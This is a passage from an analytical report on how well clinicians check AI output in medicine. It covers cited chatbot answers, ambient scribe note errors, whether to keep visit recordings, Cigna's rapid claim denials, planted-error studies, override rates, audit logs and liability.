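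A study comparing the effects of different kinds of citation would need far more wrong advice than CORA produced. Suppose physicians keep 80% of their right answers when wrong advice has no citation and 65% when it has an on-topic one. Researchers would need about 140 decisions in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, counting only cases where the physician's first answer was right. CORA's study had 48 such decisions in total. If first answers are right about 71% of the time, as they were for CORA's physicians, a study of four kinds of citation would need nearly 800 cases with wrong advice. If each physician reviewed 16 cases, half with wrong advice, the study would need about 100 physicians. The true number would be higher, because decisions by the same physician are not independent.

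Physicians who see wrong advice half the time will probably become suspicious, and their behaviour would then reveal little about how physicians use a tool that is usually right. Giving wrong advice in a quarter of the cases would be more realistic but would require twice as many physicians. Even then, the experiment would use written cases, because deliberately giving wrong advice about real patients would be unethical.

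Such a trial should also let some physicians ignore the sources, and the software should record what they open. CORA's physicians had to rate every passage, so their results apply to doctors who read the sources, and it isn't clear how many do.

### How often clinicians open the sources

OpenEvidence is a chatbot for clinicians that gives long answers with many citations. About 65% of American doctors used it in April 2026, according to the company's figures in NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. NBC interviewed more than two dozen people, including doctors, hospital administrators and medical students. Most of the doctors NBC asked about the links said they click them only when an answer is unexpected, according to Gizmodo's *Your doctor is most likely consulting this free AI chatbot, report says*.

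This is based on a few doctors' recollections of their own habits, and usage logs might differ. The habit is a sensible way to save time and would catch some errors. It would not have caught the potassium error, because a doctor expects a standard dose for a patient with "normal" creatinine. It would also help little when the doctor shares the software's mistake, because the software's answer would not surprise her.

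Ding and colleagues found that participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. A check meant only that the participant moved the mouse over the citation, which displayed the web address. Participants can't have opened and read the cited pages more often than that, and probably did so less often. People who checked tended to report less trust. They may have checked because they already had doubts, which would fit what the doctors told NBC.

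Few studies seem to have measured how often clinicians open citations. A study of Duke Health's Scout, which answers questions about a patient's chart and attaches a citation to each claim, could have done so. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinical staff complete tasks with and without Scout in a randomised trial, and instructed the Scout users to verify their work. The average time per task fell from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes with Scout, and senior physicians who did not know which tool had been used judged the work no less accurate. In a concurrent pilot, over 200 staff submitted 6,641 queries. The main results cover the users' roles, questions and ratings, but not how many citations they opened.

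Gao and colleagues also checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found six without proper support. One recurring fault was relying on old information that a newer document contradicted. A clinician who opened the citation for such a claim would probably find a genuine note that agreed with it. As with Monday's creatinine, she would have to look for a newer document to discover the error.

A better interface might encourage clinicians to check sources more often. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested one that opens the original note at the matching sentence when a user clicks a sentence in the summary. The 46 clinicians in the study, which used invented patient charts, rated its usability highly, at an average of 86 out of 100, and liked being able to check the statements that mattered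 to them. The study does not report how many statements they checked.

The software in that study finds the matching sentence by similarity of meaning and labels the match "verified" if the similarity score is at least 0.70. But similar sentences can contradict each other, as "creatinine normal on Monday" and "creatinine raised on Monday" do, so a match could make a wrong statement appear supported. A clinician who reads the highlighted sentence carefully should notice the contradiction, but may miss it if they trust the match.

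Hospitals could log which sources clinicians open before they accept a draft. The log would identify citations that nobody reads, which hospitals could then stop counting as a safeguard. It would be much weaker evidence that someone had checked a draft properly. In CORA's study, there were 15 cases where physicians saw support for a wrong answer and gave up a right one. They had rated the sources in all 15, so a log of opened sources would have shown every one of those decisions as checked.

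## AI-written visit notes: tracing a sentence to the recording

When software drafts a visit note, the note has to be checked against the visit itself, not a guideline or a trial. The clinician who reviews the draft was at the visit, which should make checking easier, but she may review it hours later, after seeing many other patients. Anyone who reads the note a year later will have only the records of the visit that the hospital kept.

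The software, often called an ambient scribe, records the conversation through a phone or microphone and transcribes it using speech recognition. A language model then writes a note from the transcript, usually under standard headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician edits the draft and signs it into the EHR. Even a perfect transcript can lead to a bad note. *For the record*, a review of the technology, points out that transcription needs only fidelity to what people said, while writing the note takes judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out.

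Some products link the note to the conversation. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* describes one such feature. A clinician highlights any text in the draft, the software highlights the matching passage of the transcript, and she can play the original audio. This saves her from searching a long transcript. But as with other citations, the linked passage may not support the sentence.

### A halved dose, checked three ways

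Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in *One note in three*. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day and called it the full dose. The note listed "500mg up to four times daily", which is half that dose.

A later reader with only the signed note would have little reason to doubt the dose, because 500 mg is a normal tablet and four times a day is a normal schedule. Patients can buy paracetamol without a prescription, so the EHR may have no order to check the note against. The transcript makes the error obvious, even without the audio, because it includes the word "two", which the note omits.

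Suppose instead that the speech-recognition software had made the mistake. It could treat the "to two" in "up to two 500 milligram tablets" as a repeated word and write "up to 500 milligram tablets". *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products, found that transcripts often had repeated or omitted words, particularly with four of the products. The model might then write the halved dose in the note, and a clinician who clicked on it would see a transcript passage that seemed to confirm it. She would have to play the audio to find the error.

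| What went wrong | Signed note only | Note and transcript | Note and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model halved the dose | Found only if the clinician remembers what she said | Found | Found |
| Speech recognition dropped "two" | The same | Missed, because the two texts agree | Found |
| The clinician said "one" but meant "two" | Found only if she notices the slip | Missed | Missed |
| The note leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned | Found only if she remembers it | Found if someone reads or searches the whole transcript | Found if someone listens to the whole visit |
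| The note invents an examination | Found if she remembers doing none | Usually found, because no passage supports it | Usually found |
| An interpreter mistranslated the patient | Missed | Missed if the transcript has only the interpreter's version | Found if the listener speaks the patient's language |

The last row describes a real problem. In the simulated visits in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into its notes, and another carried 12.

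A reader who only glances at the linked passage can miss some errors. In another of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then corrected herself and chose a wrist brace. Two products recorded the splint as treatment given. A link to the words "thumb spica" (the splint's medical name) would seem to support the note unless the reader continued to the next sentence.

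The recording doesn't always contain the right answer. During a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That entry could lead someone to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Playing the recording would show that the entry had no basis, but a clinician would have to ask the patient again to find out whether the allergy was real.

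Omissions are the hardest errors to find with linked evidence, because the clinician starts from text in the note and an omission leaves no text to highlight. Automated checkers also have difficulty with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' study, tested language models that read the transcript and the note and flag problems. The models scored 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the fault was a missing fact. Listing the facts in the transcript, then looking for each one in the note, worked better, but the best version of this method caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

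### How often the notes are wrong

Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 31.3% of 565 notes. A language model went through every note twelve times and proposed thousands of possible errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of the more important ones, and a third settled disagreements. They rejected about nine in ten. The remaining 618 findings probably represent around 265 distinct errors, since different passes often found the same one.

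The percentage of notes found to contain errors depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is about what counts as an error. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 27.8%. When Fox and colleagues told one of the panel's models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before sign-off, the figure rose to 96.5%. Clinicians seem closer to the lenient standard. A physician on the research team, who didn't know which candidate errors the panel had verified, upheld 20 of 21 verified ones, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But they also upheld all 13 of the rejected candidates included in the samples. Either the panel was too strict, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

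The scribes in this test had no access to a patient record, which in a hospital might have supplied the patient's name, sex and visit date. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The patients were often actors, and nobody wrote notes by hand for comparison, so the study can't show whether scribes are worse than doctors. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's comparison that reported invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

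*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on real visits at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. About 32% of the rated drafts had at least one problem. Omissions appeared in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and misattributed or wrongly included content in 9.3%. Fox and colleagues' strict panel found similar rates, 31.3% for any error and 15.4% for omissions, but the two studies judged errors so differently that the match may be a coincidence. In 5.3% of the rated Davis drafts, the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. The physicians were volunteers who rated drafts from their own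 visits, usually the same day and from memory, so they may have missed errors about details they had forgotten.

Rates per note and per sentence are also easy to confuse. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study that found invented content in 1.47% of note sentences, which looks much lower than 11.5% of notes. But if those sentences were spread randomly, a 40-sentence note would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853⁴⁰).

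### What clinicians change

Edit rates are an attractive measure of quality because hospitals can compare drafts with signed notes automatically, but a difference between two scribes' rates might mostly reflect which doctors used them. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in the 960 notes for which the vendor had data, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found a small group of heavy editors, 13.5% of the total, who seemed to restructure whole drafts.

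Clinicians' editing also varies by setting. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* found that clinicians added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none. But across 62,811 note sections from 33 specialties, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians deleted more sentences than they added, about 3.4 per section compared with 2.6.

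Many of these changes concern medical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits to notes from 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures and other orders, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medication. Only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded. One clinician corrected a dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg.

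That edit looks like a correction of a misheard word, but others are ambiguous. If a clinician adds that a cramp comes at night, the scribe may have left out something the patient said, or the clinician may have known it from an earlier visit. Guo and colleagues' comparison of drafts with final notes can't distinguish between the two. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses GPT-4o to divide each revision into changes with a single purpose and label the likely reason for each, such as a factual error or an omission. This is more informative than counting words, but the model has to infer the reason from the text. To confirm that the scribe made a mistake, someone needs the transcript or the audio.

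The share of words changed is also a poor guide to how much an edit matters. Correcting "500mg" to "1g" in a 300-word note changes 0.3% of it. A doctor who rewrites every paragraph in her own style might change half the note without correcting anything.

### What an unedited note means

In the Davis data, physicians signed 14.9% of the notes without changing a word. The signature and edit count don't show whether they read these drafts and found nothing to fix or signed them without reading them.

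Physicians in that pilot reported no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so many drafts were probably fit to sign without edits. But Taylor and colleagues did not match the ratings to the edit counts note by note, so nobody can tell whether the unedited notes were the good ones. They suggest tracking changes in the share of unedited notes as an early sign that physicians have become less careful. A rise could mean that, but an improved model would also cause one.

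A hospital could test whether clinicians read the notes they sign unedited by checking a random sample of those notes against their recordings. Suppose 30% of all drafts contain an error worth correcting. In a sample of 50 unedited notes, about 15 should contain such an error if clinicians signed without reading, but few should if they read carefully. Unedited notes may come from simpler visits, whose drafts contain fewer errors, so the fair comparison is with unreviewed drafts of similar visits.

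A doctor can correct the spelling of a name and sign the rest unread, so edits don't prove a careful review. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that interviews simulated patients and drafts notes for a physician to approve. Physicians edited the notes often, but independent raters found no significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and management plans.

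### Keep the recording or delete it

All of these checks need the recording, but there are good reasons to delete it. It captures everything said in the room, including remarks about relatives and things the clinician would never write down. It can leak, and a lawyer can demand it. A recording may also protect a doctor who gave the right warning, but a hospital that stores thousands of them can't know in advance which will help or hurt.

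NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals*, written for staff who manage health information, leans towards deleting the recording and transcript. The hospital or practice could delete them once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* reports this more strongly, saying that organisations should typically delete them.

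This rule wrongly treats sign-off as proof that someone checked the note. If a doctor signs without reading the note, her signature still permits the deletion of the only evidence that could reveal this. Sign-off matters even more in Great Britain. According to Fox and colleagues, the regulator there does not class a scribe that summarises consultations as a medical device, because a clinician reviews the summary. NHS England also expects organisations to audit their notes continually, which is a good reason to use the exception for monitoring.

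One British practice does not record patients. According to Kafico's *Heidi Scribe Patient Information Guide* (2025), the doctor dictates after the patient has left, and the software deletes the audio once the note is final. This greatly reduces the privacy problem, but even if someone kept the dictation, it could not reveal anything the doctor had forgotten about the visit.

In Canada, the rules vary by province. Ontario's privacy commissioner issued guidance on AI scribes in January 2026. Mondaq's *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines* explains that Ontario's health privacy law limits recording to what the purpose requires. In British Columbia, private clinics must be able to show that a reasonable person would find the recording appropriate and that no less intrusive method would do. Aird & Berlis' *The rise of AI scribes*, a law firm's commentary,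 advises organisations to ask whether the vendor destroys the audio after making the transcript. Destroying the audio protects privacy, but it also removes the evidence needed to detect a dropped "two", possibly before the doctor has seen the draft.

In the United States, HIPAA sets no retention period for these recordings, so how long they are kept depends on state law, the hospital and its vendor. Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* describes San Diego providers that also differ on consent. UC San Diego Health asks for written consent every year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. Kaiser Permanente's staff are supposed to ask permission before they use the tool.

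A hospital could keep a random sample of recordings, with patients' consent, for long enough to audit the notes. If it kept 2%, it could estimate its error rate while holding far less sensitive audio. This would rarely help an injured patient, though, because her visit would have a one in fifty chance of being in the sample. To investigate individual complaints, the hospital would have to keep every recording for at least as long as patients usually take to notice a mistake.

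### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

On 26 November 2025, Jose Saucedo, a patient, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital and clinic group, in San Diego Superior Court. His complaint alleges that Sharp used Abridge's app to record visits without patients' knowledge or consent. It also alleges that the software automatically added statements to patients' charts that the patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented" (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

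Saucedo says he learned of the recording when he read the notes from his appointment in July. He says the clinic apologised, acknowledged recording him, and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation, and Abridge did not respond to Sisson's questions. On its support pages, Abridge tells clinicians to follow their organisation's consent policy and suggests words for asking permission.

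These are allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on them. No dismissal or settlement seems to have been reported, but the case's current status is unclear. TechTarget reports a similar suit, filed in federal court in April 2026, against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian providers that used Abridge. Its claims are also allegations.

Hospitals might prefer to keep as little audio as possible partly because of the potential penalties. The Sharp complaint cites a penalty of $5,000 per violation and estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. If a court accepted both figures and counted one violation per patient, the total would be $500 million. But deleting the audio afterwards would not undo an unlawful recording.

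Linked evidence also would not reliably show whether a patient had consented. Staff should ask before they start recording, so the audio may not include even a proper request. A clinic needs a separate record of consent, such as a signed form or an entry the patient makes herself, and the scribe should not be able to write it.

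## Approval times, edits and overrides: what records of human review show

A hospital that wants to know whether clinicians check an AI's work can look at how long they took to approve it, what they changed and what they rejected. The best-known example of approval times comes from health insurance, where doctors were deciding whether to pay for care that patients had already received. The system involved was a rule-based one that matched billing codes, not an AI agent, but the example is useful because few organisations' sign-off records have become public in such detail.

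### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna had a list, called PXDX for "procedure-to-diagnosis", of which tests and treatments it would pay for with which conditions. When a claim didn't match the list, software turned it down and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

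A person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor said that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", so the average was probably calculated by dividing the time spent on a batch by the number of claims in it. If so, doctors didn't spend even 1.2 seconds looking at most claims individually.

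One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that the patient was deficient. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer overturned it about seven months after the test. Few patients take an appeal to an outside reviewer, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PXDX denial at all. The number of successful appeals is therefore a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

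Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews did not deny anyone care, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It declined to give details. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denied in its answer to the complaint that PxDx is an "algorithm".

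If the figures are accurate, the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the software's decisions. The short times do not show that the denials were wrong, because a matching rule can give the correct result without a doctor's help.

Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. The company therefore looked at these times regularly, but apparently as a measure of output. Some executives asked whether such fast denials were lawful, and a former official said the legal department had approved the idea.

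### What followed in court

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors did review the claims and could approve or deny them. Judge Dale Drozd was not persuaded. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he wrote that a doctor allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm at an average of 1.2 seconds per request. At that stage of the case, he had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true.

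The judge in the Cigna case let the patients' claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

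Cigna's records also helped its defence. A Cigna medical officer stated that every patient denied through PxDx receives a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, so the judge found that the system had not been used on those three patients' claims and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on its use. He may well have been right, but patients can hardly challenge the company's account without access to the software's own log.

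By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class-action status on 29 October. The trial was then set for November 2027. A similar case was under way in Connecticut, but no trial had yet tested the 1.2-second figure.

In June 2026 the AMA called for insurers to disclose whether a qualified physician had reviewed a decision, according to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. A yes-or-no disclosure would reveal little about a system like PxDx, because Cigna could answer yes. Patients would learn more if the insurer also had to disclose how long the review took and whether the doctor had opened the patient's file.

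### Doctors who reviewed drafts with planted errors

Approval times can't show whether there was an error to find, but researchers can plant errors themselves, as Biro and colleagues (2025) did in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors were gone.

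The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65–75%) failed to deal adequately with each error. Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited.

Those two ranges imply that, for each faulty draft, four to eight of the 20 physicians made edits but left the error at least partly in place. A hospital that counted every edited draft as reviewed would have considered those physicians careful. An edit is weak evidence that someone checked the facts, as it is with AI-written visit notes.

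The simulation was small, used a single hospital system and involved no real patients. Human review can also do much better than it did there. *For the record* cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. The difference probably depends on the kind of error, the time available and whether the reviewer has something to compare the text with.

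Physicians also seem to edit more in practice than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, reported by C4TBH, found that drafts could add editing work. We can't tell from these findings how many errors remained, because nobody had planted errors to count.

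Some systems write the evidence of human review before any review happens. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces an AI draft that ends with a line saying the message "was reviewed and edited by" a named person. If that line is part of the draft, it appears whether or not the person reads the rest.

Planted errors have also misled physicians making diagnoses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the rest. All 44 had taken 20 hours of AI training, so training alone does not seem to solve the problem.

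Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. In a hospital's records, most of these wrong classifications would look like a radiologist agreeing with a reliable tool.

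### Why the override rate can't measure judgement

Hospitals have far more data on overrides of medication alerts than on overrides of AI advice. When a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe for the patient, the EHR shows a warning, and she can either cancel the order or override the warning and give a reason. Overrides are very common. One explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings start dismissing all of them. Another is that the doctor has information that the software lacks.

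An override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were appropriate. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) looked at 157,483 alerts and reviewed a sample of the overrides against patients' charts. Doctors overrode warnings about kidney function and allergies at nearly the same rate, 78.0% and 77.4%. In the sample, reviewers judged only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides.

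The same thing can happen with an AI agent. Suppose two wards each receive 100 draft orders, 80 right and 20 wrong, and each overrides 20.

| | Advice right (80) | Advice wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (80) | Good advice used: ward A 78, ward B 64 | Error missed: ward A 2, ward B 16 |
| Overridden (20) | Good advice lost: ward A 2, ward B 16 | Error caught: ward A 18, ward B 4 |

Ward A catches 90% of the errors. Ward B might as well have rejected one order in five at random. Both have an override rate of 20%, because that rate mixes three quantities:

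override rate = (share of advice that is wrong × share of errors caught) + (share of advice that is right × share of good advice rejected).

For ward A this is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025, and for ward B it is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2. Both come to 0.2, so a manager who knows only the total can't work out the numbers that produced it.

A fall in the override rate is as ambiguous as a rise in the share of unedited visit notes. To interpret it, someone has to judge a random sample of the orders, including the accepted ones. Chart reviews of medication alerts usually sample only the overrides, so they fill in the bottom row of the table but don't count the missed errors.

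### Whether the recorded reasons are true

A recorded reason should help to separate good overrides from bad ones, if it is true. Slight and colleagues (2013) checked the accuracy of recorded reasons in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction warnings in primary care. They randomly picked eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode the most warnings and compared all 496 with the patients' charts.

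The reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of those, the clinician's stated reason was that she would monitor the patient as recommended, which is a good reason to prescribe two drugs that interact. The charts showed this monitoring in only 43 of the 121 cases (35.5%). In another 78 of the 496 overrides, the clinician wrote that the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the reviewers found no evidence of this in the chart.

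Some of these clinicians may have asked the patient and not written down the answer, and others may have meant to order a blood test and forgotten. Some probably picked whichever reason closed the window fastest. Because the researchers chose the heaviest users of the override button, the results may not hold for clinicians in general. Still, a hospital that counted "will monitor" overrides as justified would have been wrong about most of these patients.

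*Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (Wong et al., 2018) followed 2,448 overrides and found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Sicker patients may account for part of the gap, but it suggests that the reviewers' judgements of which overrides were appropriate reflected a real difference in risk.

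### What EHR audit logs can add

An EHR's audit log can show what a clinician opened before she approved something, without relying on her own account. In the potassium case, the doctor signed the order two minutes after the agent drafted it. If the log shows that she opened the laboratory results in between, she at least had a chance to see Thursday's creatinine. If she went straight from the draft to the signature, she probably relied on the draft.

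Even then, there are innocent explanations. The doctor may have looked at the results an hour earlier on the ward round, or a junior doctor may have opened them and told her the value. An analyst who searches the log only for her name would miss a check that two people shared, so it is better to pull every action the team took on that patient's chart.

Measuring how long a doctor looked is harder, because the log records clicks, not attention. Analysts estimate durations from the gaps between actions, and have to decide how long a gap can be before they assume the user has stopped working. Epic's standard reports have used a cutoff of about five seconds without mouse or keyboard activity, and those of Cerner, now Oracle Health, about 45. If a doctor studies a graph of creatinine results for 40 seconds without touching the mouse or keyboard, Cerner's reports could count all of that time and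 Epic's very little.

Rule, Chiang and Hribar (2020), in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*, reviewed 85 studies and found that researchers calculated similar measures in different ways and that most had not validated theirs. Researchers who have validated their measures have generally compared the log with an observer's timings. This comparison can confirm that a doctor spent four minutes in the chart, but not whether she used the time well.

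To validate the log as a measure of review, researchers would need to know which reviewers caught an error. They could repeat the patient-message simulation in a working copy of the EHR, record what each physician opened, and see whether those who opened the chart fixed more errors. No published study seems to have done this for AI drafts. There is some reason to doubt that they would fix more, since the physicians in the CORA experiment gave up right answers after reading and rating the sources.

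For now, logs are better at ruling out review than at confirming it. A 300-word note takes about 75 seconds to read, so a doctor who signs it six seconds after first opening it has not read all of it. If she signs after three minutes, she may have read it closely or been doing something else. A hospital could look for approvals that were too fast to be reviews, but setting a minimum time would be unwise because staff could meet it by leaving the window open.

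### Who gets the blame

A record of an override can become evidence against the clinician who overrode the AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 50.0% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. In a second case, about lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

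*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. About 2,000 American adults read a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to provide standard care, but rejecting advice to provide unusual care gave her no comparable protection.

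Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. But doctors may well act on the same intuition, and logging would then weaken the review it is meant to document. If a doctor expects a logged disagreement to count against her, the safest choice for her is to accept the advice, even when she suspects it is wrong for the patient.

The AMA wants to remove this pressure by law. On 9 November 2026, its House of Delegates adopted a policy to seek laws protecting physicians from liability when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also holds that when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician. It followed an October framework that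 divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. In that framework, the AMA also criticizes indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide who pays if someone sues (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

The AMA represents physicians, so its position is no surprise. Neither document changes the law. The chart reviews of medication alerts found many overrides that were plainly bad for the patient, and immunity for every rejection would cover those too. A legislature could protect only rejections with a recorded reason that the chart supports. A doctor who *accepts* bad advice would still be in a weaker position, because she would have to show that the product was defective.

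A broader objection is that logging human review moves blame from the people who design and buy a system to the person who clicks "approve". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A vendor can point to the approval and say that a qualified clinician made the decision. The objection is right if the log records only names and approvals.

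A fuller log can instead reveal flaws in how the review process was designed. According to ProPublica, one Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. If she had worked full-time on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each claim. Nobody could examine a patient's file in that time, so the figures suggest that whoever designed the process was as responsible as the doctor who signed. A hospital's log could similarly show that a doctor had ten minutes to clear 40 drafts.

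This defence works only if the clinician, or someone acting for her, can get the figures. Cigna's scorecards became public only because journalists obtained internal records. A hospital that logs staff approvals should therefore give staff access to their own data, including the number of items it expected them to review.

### What an override record should contain

The studies above suggest the following fields.

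| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The agent's proposal, with the model and prompt version | Nobody can tell whether an update caused a run of overrides |
| The values and dates on the reviewer's screen | She looks careless for missing something that was not there |
| Her decision (accepted, changed, rejected or left unused) and the final text | A doctor who ignores the draft and writes her own reply drops out of the count |
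| A coded reason, with room for a few words | "Not appropriate" gives the people who maintain the agent nothing to fix |
| Times of display and decision, batch size and number of items waiting | An impossible workload looks like one person's negligence |
| What happened next, including any promised monitoring | A reason that was never true counts as a good one |
| For a random sample, an independent judgement of whether she was right | Missed errors stay invisible |

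Software can fill in most of this, so the clinician has to supply only the reason, which can be short. The pharmacist who stopped the lisinopril renewal wrote "K 5.9 on 7 June, urgent care", which was enough to identify the missing result. A long compulsory form would probably produce worse data, because a hurried doctor will choose the first option on the list or accept the draft to avoid filling it in.

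The same fields should cover acceptances as well as overrides. The potassium error was an acceptance, and a record built around overrides because they look unusual could miss errors like it.

### Has feeding the records back improved review?

Hospitals have used override records to repair the software. *Cranky comments* (Aaron et al., 2019) examined 120 alert rules that had each drawn at least ten written comments from clinicians who overrode them. Of these rules, 62 were broken and 13 more could be improved. Ranking the rules by number of comments did no better than chance at finding the broken ones. Ranking them by irritated language did much better, and 16 of the top 20 were broken. Angry override comments may therefore help hospitals find faulty alerts, provided somebody reads them.

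That improves the advice, but it doesn't make anyone better at reviewing it. There is general evidence that clinicians respond to data about their own practice. A Cochrane review by Ivers and colleagues (2012), *Audit and feedback*, covered 140 trials and found a typical improvement of 4.3 percentage points in how often clinicians followed recommended practice. The San Diego sepsis trial also reported better compliance after targeted feedback. The clinicians in these studies were not learning to catch a machine's mistakes, and no published study seems to show that giving reviewers their own approval times or override records helps them catch more errors in AI output.

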